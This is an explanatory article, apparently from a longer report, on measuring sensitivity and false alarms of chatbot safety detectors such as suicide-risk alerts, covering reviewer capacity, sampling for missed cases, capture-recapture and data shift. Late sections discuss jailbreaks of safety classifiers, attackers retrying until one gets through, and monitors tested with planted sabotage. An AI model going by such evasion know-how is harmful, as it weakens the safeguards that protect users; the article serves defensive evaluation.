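If a person has to approve the response, a flag has no effect until someone reads it. The number of flags a team can read is the number of reviewers times the hours each works times the flags each reads per hour. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) models moderation this way. It ranks tweets by a hatefulness score, assumes moderators read from the top until their time runs out, and calculates the share of all hateful tweets they reach.

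If the 10 million messages arrive in one day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing the cascade's 9,750 flags takes 325 hours, or about 54 reviewers reading for six hours each. The single detector's 104,700 flags would require about 582 reviewers.

If the review team is even slightly too small, unread flags accumulate. A team of 50 can read 9,000 flags a day, which leaves 750 unread. After 12 days the backlog is a full day's work, so a new flag waits a day if the team reads in order of arrival. Even a team that keeps up on average may be too slow for a suicide alert when many flags arrive at once. The cascade produces about 406 flags in an average hour, which 14 reviewers can read. If a tenth of the day's flags arrive in the busiest hour, the operator needs 33 people reading during that hour to avoid a backlog.

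A team that can't read every flag should read the highest-scoring ones first. This misses fewer cases than picking at random, though it has the same effect as raising the threshold. If the team reads a random half of the cascade's flags, sensitivity falls from 95% to about 48%. An operator should count a flag that nobody reads in time as a miss. Otherwise, it could truthfully report that its detector meets a 95% target while many of the people it flagged get no response.

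Ranking need not depend on the score alone. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), which deals with wrong answers from language models, argues that priority should also depend on how much harm an error does, what the review costs, and whether a reviewer can do anything about it. In the paper's own test, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure when reviewers could read 20% of the answers. It did better on another, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer can fix. The argument is still fairly convincing for suicide alerts, because a message from two minutes ago may deserve attention before a slightly higher-scoring one from yesterday.

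### Two cutoffs

Reviewers can also skip the clear cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two cutoffs. The system dismisses items below the lower cutoff, acts automatically on items above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. Kramár and colleagues describe the same arrangement for Gemini, with an expensive language model in place of the person.

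Muric and Minton show that if both errors are equally bad and the scores are true probabilities, reviewers should read the items closest to 50%. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the most useful items to review are elsewhere. For an item with probability *p* of being real, a perfect reviewer saves

value of a review = the smaller of *p* × C_FN and (1 − *p*) × C_FP

where C_FN is the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. This value is highest at the cost-based threshold from the previous section. If a miss is as bad as 280 false alarms, that threshold is 0.36%, and reviewing an item there is worth twice as much as reviewing one at 50%. An operator who sent reviewers the items around 50% would be using them mainly to prevent false alarms, which it considers the minor error.

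In Muric and Minton's simulations, each additional review helps less than the one before. They also applied the method to their own software for matching database records, and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of items sent to reviewers. But they had no true labels for these records, so the estimate depends on the software's probabilities being correct.

When a language model does the first round of moderation, its score may not reliably show when it is wrong. Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, train a second model to predict the moderator's errors from the probabilities it assigned to its words and other signs of uncertainty. Cases where the moderator's decision looks unreliable go to a person. In their tests with several language models, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing measures of uncertainty. The method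 is less likely to help when the moderator confidently labels a real case harmless, since there may be no sign of uncertainty.

### Reviewers who stop paying attention

Muric and Minton assume that reviewers never make mistakes, and they name this as a limitation. Reviewers are another stage of the cascade, with their own sensitivity. If they recognise 90% of the real cases they read, the overall sensitivity of the example's cascade falls from 95% to 85.5%.

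Reviewers may also become less accurate as the share of false alarms grows. Hospital staff who hear many false alarms start to ignore or dismiss them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. With the single detector at 95% sensitivity, a reviewer reads about 21 harmless messages for every real case. At 99% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, the reviewer reads about 100. If this causes reviewers to recognise 90% of the real cases they read instead of 95%, the operator would find 89.1% of all cases at the more sensitive setting, compared with 90.3% at the less sensitive one, and reviewers would have nearly five times as much to read.

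The size of this effect will differ between teams, but an operator can measure it by mixing known cases into the queue at a low rate and counting how many the reviewers escalate. Grouping alerts by user instead of reviewing each message separately also helps, because a novelist who sets off the detector 30 times then takes up one place in the queue.

### From alert to contact

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) studied a mental-health chatbot named Sona and followed alerts through to the attempt to reach the person. The participants were adults recruited online in two groups. The second group had 650 people, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety.

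Any answer other than "not at all" to a questionnaire item about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm raised an alert. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, also read each conversation after it ended and could raise an alert. A clinician then tried to reach the participant by phone, text message or email, and assessed the risk with a standard set of questions.

Over 30 days, there were 284 alerts among 172 participants, 234 from the questionnaire and 50 from conversations. Clinicians first tried to contact participants after an average of 11.5 minutes, but Glasner and colleagues could calculate this for only 91 alerts. The clinicians reached 73 of the 172 participants, or 42%. In an earlier group, where clinicians phoned and then sent an email if nobody answered, they reached 25 of 81.

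Follow-up can go wrong even after a correct alert, as it did for one participant. The questionnaire raised an alert at the start of the study, but clinicians could not reach the participant by phone, email or text message. A month later, a second alert led to a text exchange in which the participant disclosed current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police made contact in person. The participant denied any intent and received information about local services.

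More than half of the 99 participants whom clinicians never reached by phone talked to the chatbot again after the day of their first alert. Glasner and colleagues suggest studying whether the chatbot could ask the follow-up questions itself.

On an outside benchmark, the detector flagged all 58 conversations that clinical experts had labelled as active suicidal ideation (95% interval 94% to 100%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 harmless ones. However, the harmless group left out ambiguous conversations, which are likely to cause many of the false alarms in real use. Glasner and colleagues could not measure how many cases the detector missed among their own participants.

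It is also hard to say how many of the alerts were false. Clinicians completed 71 assessments with 53 participants. Thirty were negative, 40 found past or recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt but no current thoughts, and one found current suicidal thoughts. An operator would count 41 of the 71 as real cases if looking for anyone who might need support, but only one if looking for people in immediate danger.

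Phoning everyone would be very difficult at the scale of ChatGPT. Calling a million users a week for ten minutes each would take more than 5,500 callers, each spending 30 hours a week on the phone.

### Matching the response to the certainty

An operator can apply the cost rule from the previous section to each response separately. The numbers of accepted false alarms below are made up, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be.

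| Response | False alarms accepted per real case | Lowest probability at which to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show a banner with helplines | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Have a person read the conversation | 100 | 1% |
| Alert a relative | 1 | 50% |
| Ban an account for misuse | 0.1 | 91% |

The rule applies to each message rather than to the average. About half of the cascade's flags are real, but those just above the threshold are probably less likely to be, so the cascade alone shouldn't trigger a call to relatives. If reviewers forward 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, about 4,280 real cases and 250 false alarms remain, and precision is 94%. The operator can show the banner to everyone the cascade flags and alert relatives only in the cases reviewers forward.

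OpenAI has a similar range of responses for ChatGPT. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* lists some of the mildest, such as moving a sensitive chat to a safer model or suggesting a break in a long session. These are only a small inconvenience to a wrongly flagged user. At the other extreme, chief executive Sam Altman said in late 2025 that it might be reasonable to call the authorities when a young person seriously discusses suicide and the parents can't be reached. OpenAI had no final policy on this at the time.

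The Trusted Contact feature falls between these. ChatGPT warns the user before alerting the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*, so a user flagged by mistake can at least prepare the contact. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend* reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that even after human review, a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". The feature is also optional, so it does not cover users who have not named a contact, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) points out that setting it up may be hard for someone already in crisis.

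Account bans need the most evidence, because the user loses the whole service. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for grouping similar conversations. According to the paper, Anthropic doesn't automatically ban or restrict accounts for appearing in a suspicious group; authorised staff investigate first. Anthropic also generally doesn't remove an account for a single request for sexually explicit content, although its rules forbid them.

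### What a false alarm does to people

Even when a reviewer dismisses a false alarm within a minute, a stranger has read a private conversation. In the cascade example, this happens with nearly 5,000 harmless messages. Mistakes at later stages do more damage. A notification can reveal to a relative something the user wanted to keep private, or frighten the relative for no reason, and an unneeded welfare check brings police to someone's door.

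False alarms are also more common on some topics than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Even with an overall false-positive rate of only 0.05%, a detector would block one in 20 harmless chemistry requests if those requests made up 1% of harmless traffic and accounted for all the false alarms. The operator should therefore report the rate separately for the kinds of harmless requests that are likely to set off the detector.

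Wrongly flagged users may also change what they say. Glasner and colleagues think some participants may have understated their suicidal thoughts because they knew a clinician might call, and that others may have avoided the calls. If so, a heavy response to uncertain alerts makes later cases harder to detect. Glasner and colleagues suggest reserving direct contact for more acute disclosures.

Clear warning may reduce the problem. Seven Sona participants who had triggered alerts gave interviews. Several appreciated the contact but were surprised by it, even when they remembered the notice that a clinician might call. Some wanted a more explicit warning at sign-up. Participants who never answered the clinicians might well have been less positive.

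### Finding and removing clusters of false alarms

Because false alarms share causes, an operator can often remove many of them at once. The simplest way to find these causes is to read the harmless items with the highest scores. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* used this method and found that, on average across languages, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% by hatefulness score were offensive but not aimed at a protected group.

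For private conversations, Clio can find such groups with much less human reading. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. They compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. When a group had many flags but a low average rating, the flags were likely false alarms.

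Three such groups were requests for help with résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The résumés may have set off the classifiers because they contain a lot of personal information, which also appears in attempts to track or target someone.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so an operator can repeat the comparison often. But it treats the model's rating as the truth and misses any mistakes the model shares with the classifier, so someone still has to check a sample from each suspicious group. Clio also finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it can't show whether a single unusual flag is a false alarm.

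Once the operator knows the cause of a false alarm, it can add similar harmless examples to the training data. Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content in their constitution, made the training data more varied and reset the thresholds. When the improved classifiers covered the same range of weapons as the original prototype, they had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, whereas the prototype had refused 44% of traffic. They also stopped more of the attacks that red-teamers had used against the prototype, although nobody had yet designed attacks against the new version.

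Exempting a whole topic is riskier. Suppose 40% of the single detector's 99,950 false alarms come from fiction, and the operator stops flagging fiction. Precision rises from 4.5% to about 7%. But if 100 of the 4,750 real cases the detector used to catch came from people who wrote about their own plans as a story, sensitivity falls from 95% to 93%, and the operator no longer meets its target.

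## How can missed cases be counted?

In the worked example, the detector misses 250 of 5,000 cases. A real operator doesn't know how many cases its detector misses. Its reviewers read the flagged messages and learn how many are real cases, but the missed cases are among millions of messages that nobody reads.

### Verification bias

Suppose reviewers read all 104,700 messages that a detector flagged and confirm 4,750 real cases. This shows that the detector's precision is 4.5%, but not how many cases it missed. Its sensitivity would be 95% if it missed 250 cases and 16% if it missed 25,000.

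Verification bias arises when people seek true labels only or mainly for flagged items. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) addresses this bias in software that searches health records for patients with a particular outcome. Research teams often read the charts of all flagged patients but of few or none of the others. If they then calculate sensitivity as though those charts covered the whole cohort, they can badly misjudge it.

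Reading some unflagged items helps only if the operator accounts for how few it read. Suppose reviewers also read 100,000 random unflagged messages and find three real cases. Dividing 4,750 by 4,753 gives a sensitivity of 99.9%, which is wrong, because the reviewers read every flagged message but only one in 99 of the unflagged ones. Each miss they found therefore stands for about 99:

estimated misses = misses found × (unflagged items / unflagged items read)

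estimated sensitivity = cases caught / (cases caught + estimated misses)

This gives 297 misses and a sensitivity of 94%. In simulations, Tang and colleagues found that this weighting removed much of the bias and that the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But at least 5% of their simulated patients had the disease, a hundred times the base rate in the example. When cases are rarer, the estimate is still right on average but very uncertain. Three misses in 100,000 messages are compatible with a true sensitivity from about 85% to 99%.

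Random sampling is slow because it mostly turns up harmless messages. In the example, a 95% target requires at least 59 real cases, and finding them takes about 118,000 labels. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 real cases are enough to estimate a sensitivity of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points, but warns that finding them may be the main problem when they are rare. Finding 100 in the example would take 200,000 labels. Missed cases are rarer still, at about one in 39,600 unflagged messages.

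At these rates, reviewers' mistakes can severely distort the result. Tang and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless messages as harmful, they will report about 100 false misses in a sample of 100,000, along with the two or three true ones. The estimated sensitivity would drop from about 95% to 32%. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes little time because there are so few.

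### The rule of three

Often the reviewers will find no missed case at all. Let *p* be the share of unflagged messages that are missed cases. The chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In drug safety, the rule gives an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

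If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged messages and find no real case, up to 0.1% of unflagged messages could still be misses. The example has 9,895,300 unflagged messages, so the detector could have missed about 9,900 cases. Its sensitivity could be as low as 4,750 / (4,750 + 9,900), or 32%. Tang and colleagues use a two-sided interval with a bound of about 3.7/*n*, which lowers the figure to 28%.

| Unflagged messages read, with no case found | Misses still possible | Lowest plausible sensitivity | Chance of finding none if true sensitivity is 95% |
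| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 9,900 | 32% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 2,970 | 62% | 78% |
| 30,000 | 990 | 83% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 297 | 94% | 8% |
| 119,000 | 249 | 95% | 5% |

Finding no missed cases in 3,000 unflagged messages is weak evidence because a much worse detector would often produce the same result. A detector that missed half of all cases would do so about 24% of the time. The test at the other end of the table would prove a sensitivity of 95%, but a detector with a true sensitivity of exactly 95% has only a 5% chance of passing it.

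The rule also depends on how well the reviewers detect missed cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the search was when a report finds zero events, and restricts the rule to samples of more than 30. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the missed cases they read, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for missed cases in real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Four of the six authors work for the company, and a fifth has received research funding from it.

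Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot itself can recognise a user at risk and offer crisis resources, such as the 988 crisis line. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and triggers a banner with crisis resources. Its first stage aims for high sensitivity, and a language model then checks what that stage flags.

The team randomly sampled 20,000 sessions from users who had agreed to share data for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language-model judge checked each session four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm without suicidal intent. When the judge flagged a session and the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled disagreements.

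In September, one flag in the four runs was enough to send a session to the psychologists. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in December the team required three flags.

| | September | December | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge runs required for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
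| Sessions the classifier flagged too | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sessions sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Real cases they confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Cases in which the chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The classifier thus missed at least 80 real cases, and in 77 of them the chatbot provided crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact a person but gave no hotline. In the third, it calmed the user down without mentioning resources, though the same user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later.

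In the revised paper, the team added a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 sessions. Clinicians read these without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results and found six real cases. The judge had flagged all six at the December cutoff, along with five harmless sessions. The chatbot had given crisis resources in all six real cases.

Stamatis and colleagues don't report the classifier's sensitivity, but their counts give an upper limit. If all 456 sessions that both the judge and the classifier flagged were real cases, the classifier caught 456 of the 536 real cases among the sessions the judge flagged, or 85%. Nobody reviewed those 456 sessions for the audit, and some were probably harmless, since clinicians confirmed only six of the judge's 11 flags in the random sample. If half of the 456 were real, the figure would be 74%.

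The random sample suggests that the classifier's overall sensitivity is lower still. Six real cases in 600 sessions correspond to about 200 in 20,000. If the classifier missed 80 of those, it caught 60%. This rough estimate is also arithmetic on the published counts. The 95% interval for the number of real cases runs from 74, which is fewer than the psychologists confirmed, to about 430, which would put the sensitivity just above 80%. However, 80 is the minimum number of misses, because the psychologists did not read sessions that the judge left unflagged.

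The judge's reported sensitivity of 100% rests on six cases. The 95% interval is 54.1% to 100%, so the judge could be missing almost half of all cases. Its instructions may also be flawed. Stamatis and colleagues first told the judge that the classifier might have flagged the session, and later that the classifier had not. The second statement was wrong for at least 456 sessions and might have made the judge less likely to flag them.

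Both safeguards failed together in none of the sessions in the random sample, so by the rule of three the rate of such failures is at most 3/600, or 0.50%. But this is a share of all sessions, and only 1% of the sampled sessions contained any risk, so even a system that never offered crisis resources would have failed in only about 1% of sessions. Among the six sessions that did contain risk, zero failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39% (calculated with the exact formula, because six sessions are far too few for the rule of three).

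How serious the three known failures look also depends on the denominator. Stamatis and colleagues report 0.38% as their main rate within the audit, and the last two rows of the table below are calculated from their counts.

| Three failures as a share of | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| All 20,000 sampled sessions | 0.015% |
| The 800 sessions the judge flagged | 0.38% |
| The 536 of those that were real, if every joint flag was correct | 0.56% |
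| The 80 confirmed cases the classifier missed | 3.75% |

The last rate is the most relevant to whether the chatbot is a good backup for the classifier. It is fairly low, but with only 80 cases the true rate could be from about 1% to 11%.

To allow for cases the judge missed, the team divided the three failures by the lower limit of the judge's sensitivity and got about 5.5 failures in 20,000 sessions. This assumes the judge is as likely to flag a session in which the safeguards failed as any other real case. It may well be less likely to flag such a session, because a hint too subtle for the classifier and the chatbot could also be too subtle for the judge. Without that assumption, the random sample rules out only a failure rate above 0.50%, which is 100 failures in 20,000 sessions.

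Stamatis and colleagues had no random sample in the first version of their paper, published in January 2026, and described the 0.38% as a lower bound on the share of missed cases. The revision is a clear improvement, and they now warn that 600 sessions are too few to reveal rare kinds of misses. The audit also shows how much a second detector helps find misses. The psychologists found 80 misses by reading 344 sessions. If those were the only misses, they would have found one or two by reading 344 random sessions.

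### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

An operator can use the detector's own scores to decide which unflagged messages to review. Many missed cases probably score just below the threshold, so reviewers should read a larger share of the messages there. To keep the estimate unbiased, the operator divides the unflagged messages into bands by score and draws a random sample from each. The operator then multiplies the number of misses found in each band by the number of messages in that band and divides by the number read.

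Suppose 200 of the 250 missed cases are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages and the other 50 are spread over the remaining 9.8 million. The table compares three ways of using 20,000 labels. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimated number of missed cases.

| How the operator draws 20,000 messages | Misses it can expect to find | Typical error of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
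| At random from all unflagged messages | 0.5 | 350 |
| Half from the top band, half from the rest | 20 | 225 |
| 17% from the top band, 83% from the rest | 7 | 190 |

The last row uses Neyman allocation, which minimises the error of the estimate by sampling each band in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. It finds fewer misses than the even split but gives a better estimate, because most of the uncertainty comes from the huge lower band. An operator should sample the top band even more heavily only if it wants examples for training rather than an estimate of the detector's sensitivity.

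None of these designs can rule out the possibility that many misses have very low scores. With the even split, reviewers read 10,000 of the 9.8 million messages in the lower band and will usually find no misses. If they find none, by the rule of three there could still be about 2,900 in that band, so the sensitivity could be as low as 60%. This matters because the most worrying misses may be the ones the detector doesn't recognise at all. One Ash user had made up a code of shapes, symbols and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, though the chatbot recognised their meaning and offered crisis resources.

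*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this design for social-media platforms and points out that people still decide which items are real. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the operator gives every unflagged item some chance of selection. If the operator never samples below a certain score, it is assuming that there are no misses there.

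How much the method saves depends on the data. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested it on software that finds passages about wages in notes of meetings with firms. Reviewers drew 60 passages from each of ten score bands. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the estimated sensitivity was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) used score bands and also favoured items with suspicious scores within each band. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated error rate ninefold on one set of images, but on another dataset it was worse than weighting by score without bands. Even the most accurate classifier in that paper was wrong on 0.44% of items, whereas in the example only 0.0025% of unflagged messages are misses.

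An operator that doesn't know which risk bands contain its misses can start with a pilot. Tang and colleagues draw a random sample first and switch to sampling by risk band only if the pilot suggests a worthwhile gain. In their simulations, this helped when the misses were concentrated in certain bands and made little difference otherwise. At a base rate of 0.05%, though, a pilot may find no misses, and the operator may then have to use a second detector's scores to judge where they are.

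### Comparing two detectors

Capture–recapture estimates the number of cases that neither of two detectors found. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, and later check what share of a second catch has tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease* explains that epidemiologists do the same with lists of patients because they often don't know what share of cases a surveillance system finds.

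Suppose detector A finds 4,750 confirmed cases, detector B finds 4,000, and 3,800 are on both lists. If the two detectors miss cases independently, B's cases are a fair test of A. A found 3,800 of B's 4,000 cases, so its sensitivity is about 95%. The estimated total follows from that:

total cases = (cases A found × cases B found) / cases both found

This gives 4,750 × 4,000 / 3,800 = 5,000. Reviewers only have to read flagged messages, and B can be quite weak as long as reviewers confirm its flags.

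The method's weakness is that it assumes the two detectors are independent. Suppose another 1,000 users express themselves so indirectly that neither detector flags them. All three counts stay the same, so the operator still estimates 5,000 cases and a sensitivity of 95% for A. The true total is 6,000 cases, of which A found 79%.

When two sources tend to find the same cases, the method underestimates the total and so overestimates sensitivity. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work showing that researchers with only two sources cannot directly test the assumption that they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, so that researchers can examine the dependence between them, but found only one study that had used three.

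Language models may be especially likely to violate this assumption of independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two detectors each missed 20% of cases and their misses had the same correlation, about 13% of cases would escape both, instead of the 4% expected under independence. Capture–recapture would then estimate each detector's sensitivity at 91% instead of the true 80%.

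Using models from different companies may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found frontier models from different companies about as correlated as those from the same one. Pairing a frontier model with a smaller open-weight one worked much better and gave an average correlation of 0.07. At that correlation, the estimate in the example would be 81%, close to the truth. These correlations come from comparing answers, not from detecting harm, so an operator would have to measure them on its own cases.

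The 85% upper limit for Ash's classifier comes from the same comparison, with the judge as B. If the classifier and the judge miss the same users, the true sensitivity is lower, which would fit the 60% from the random sample. The counts are not enough to estimate the total number of cases, because Stamatis and colleagues don't report how many sessions only the classifier flagged.

False positives push the estimate the other way. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) compares a random sample with the standard capture–recapture formula for counting recurrences of breast cancer. The random sample gave an estimate of about 160 cases (interval 113 to 206), and the formula gave 178 (139 to 280). The paper attributes the higher estimate partly to false positives in one of the sources, though the difference could also be chance. An operator that draws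 its second list at random, instead of using another detector, doesn't need to assume that the two lists are independent, because random selection guarantees it.

### Planting known cases

The operator can also send invented or adapted conversations through the live system and count how many the detector flags. It knows how many of the planted conversations contain the harm, so it doesn't have to search for the misses. As with synthetic calibration cases, the resulting sensitivity applies only to conversations like the planted ones.

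Planted cases test the system around the detector as well as its threshold. A detector can perform well on a stored calibration set and still miss live cases because messages arrive in the wrong format, a server times out, or the software drops the end of long conversations. The operator should insert planted cases at the point where users' messages enter the system. It also has to mark them so that it can exclude them from its statistics and so that nobody calls a real relative or the police.

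Planted failures are particularly useful when a detector raises no alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for failures in a live AI agent system, tested beforehand with deliberate sabotage. During 12 days of live operation, the monitor raised no alarms, so its precision was undefined. The paper also counted no misses, but only because people had not noticed any relevant failure before the monitor did. The operator could have planted a few failures during those 12 days to find out whether the period was quiet or the monitor was broken.

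Outsiders can plant cases too, as Common Sense Media did when it used test accounts to check whether ChatGPT for Teens alerted parents. OpenAI objected that the alerts may not have been active yet, which shows how easily a planted case can differ from a real one. Writers who invent a user in crisis also tend to make the danger clearer than a real user would, and they are unlikely to think of a private code of shapes and colours. An operator can make its planted cases harder by modelling them on misses that reviewers found in random samples or through a second detector. As with calibration cases, it should keep those misses out of the detector's training data.

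## When does a fixed sensitivity target fail?

A sensitivity figure describes one detector on one set of cases, with one set of labels and one way of counting. If one of these changes or turns out to be wrong, the reported figure can still meet the target, so even a correct count of missed cases can mislead an operator.

### Changed data

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter from Verily Life Sciences, a health-technology company that employs eight of the nine researchers. The filter is a language model with written instructions to decide whether a message shows a mental-health crisis and, if so, to classify it by type, such as suicide, psychosis or abuse. The team ran it on 1,800 simulated messages and on 794 messages about mental health from an NVIDIA dataset. Half of the messages in each set showed a crisis. The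 last three rows of the table apply the results to the earlier example of 10 million messages with a base rate of 0.05%.

| | Simulated messages | NVIDIA messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 85.9% |
| False-positive rate | 0.8% | 14.1% |
| Real cases caught, out of 5,000 | 4,950 | 4,912 |
| False alarms | 78,000 | 1.4 million |
| Precision | 6.0% | 0.3% |

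The filter's false-positive rate rose 18-fold, but an operator that checked only whether the filter met a 99% sensitivity target would have seen no clear problem. The filter missed 7 of the 397 crises in the second set, and a filter with a true sensitivity of 99% would miss at least that many about one time in nine.

Differences between the harmless messages in the two sets probably explain most of the rise in the false positive rate. The simulated messages were about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, which are easy to tell from a crisis. The NVIDIA messages were about mental health and were much longer, averaging 71 words rather than 18. The 14.1% is therefore likely to be too high for a general chatbot, and the 0.8% too low for a therapy app. Nelson and colleagues projected precision only for base rates of 0.5% and above. At 0.5%, precision was 38% with the error rates from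 the simulated set and 3.4% with those from the NVIDIA set. They concluded that people would have to check the alerts.

Sensitivity can vary just as much between datasets. OpenAI's moderation model, which the team tested for comparison, caught 41.9% of the crises in the simulated set and 88.2% in the NVIDIA set. One reason for the low figure is that the model isn't designed to find some types of crisis in the simulated set, such as neglect. But it caught only 67.5% of even the simulated messages about suicide.

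Changes in the harmless traffic shift the false-positive rate, while changes in the real cases shift sensitivity. A change in the base rate alone affects neither, but it can still greatly reduce precision, as it did in the RARE25 endoscopy challenge. A change in the form of the input can also lower sensitivity. For example, the linear probe for Gemini, with a threshold set on short prompts, missed nearly all attacks inside very long ones.

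The detector can also change. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that platforms use to find fraud, bullying and other harms in messages. New releases came out almost daily. Between two releases dated a day apart, the vendor kept the model and changed only the software around it. On 443 test cases submitted in exactly the same form to both, sensitivity rose from 90.0% to 97.3% and the false-positive rate from 2.2% to 3.1%. The change was mostly an improvement, but a customer who had chosen a threshold the day before would not have known that both rates had changed. Tuzhykov advises platforms to record which release made each decision. Platforms could also rerun their calibration cases after each release.

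The flag rate is the easiest way to notice a change in harmless traffic, because it requires no labels. When real cases are this rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a jump from 0.8% to 14% would be obvious on the first day. But the flag rate is almost useless for noticing a fall in sensitivity. If the sensitivity of Verily's filter dropped from 99% to 50%, the number of flags in the example would fall by only 3%. To notice such a drop, the operator needs a steady supply of recent cases, including some that the detector missed. When too many of these cases score below the threshold, the operator has to reset it.

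### Attackers who keep trying

A sensitivity of 95% on past attacks means that the detector flagged 95 of every 100 of them. It isn't the probability of catching the next attacker, who can see which requests fail and try something else.

Even an attacker who learned nothing from failure would benefit from trying again. If a detector had 95% sensitivity and each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success, and 45 would give a 90% chance. At 99% sensitivity, the attacker would need 69 and 230 attempts for the same chances, which a determined person might make in an afternoon. Real attackers do learn, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first.

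Some detectors also give different answers to the same input. Tuzhykov submitted 2,332 cases to the same release three times each, and 3.2% of them received a different decision in at least one run. An operator can remove this randomness by reusing the detector's first decision when the same text comes in again.

Failed attempts are flagged, and the operator can use those flags to stop an attacker from retrying. If the operator suspends an account at its fifth flag, an attacker with a 5% chance of evading the detector on each attempt has only a 23% chance of succeeding before the suspension. This protection disappears if the attacker can easily open new accounts, so it depends as much on how the operator verifies its users as on the detector.

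A better measure for this kind of opponent is the time or effort that skilled people need to cause the first failure. The operator defines in advance what counts as a failure, gives several testers the same access and a fixed number of hours, and records how long each one takes to succeed. The operator records a tester who stops after 40 hours without success as "more than 40 hours", because leaving such testers out would make the detector look weaker than it is.

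The results are usually imprecise because failures are few. If testers find no failures in 300 hours and failures arrive at a constant rate, they can conclude from the rule of three only that the average time to a failure is probably at least 100 hours. Red-teamers found one serious jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers++ in about 1,736 hours, and under the same assumption the true average could be as short as 310 hours.

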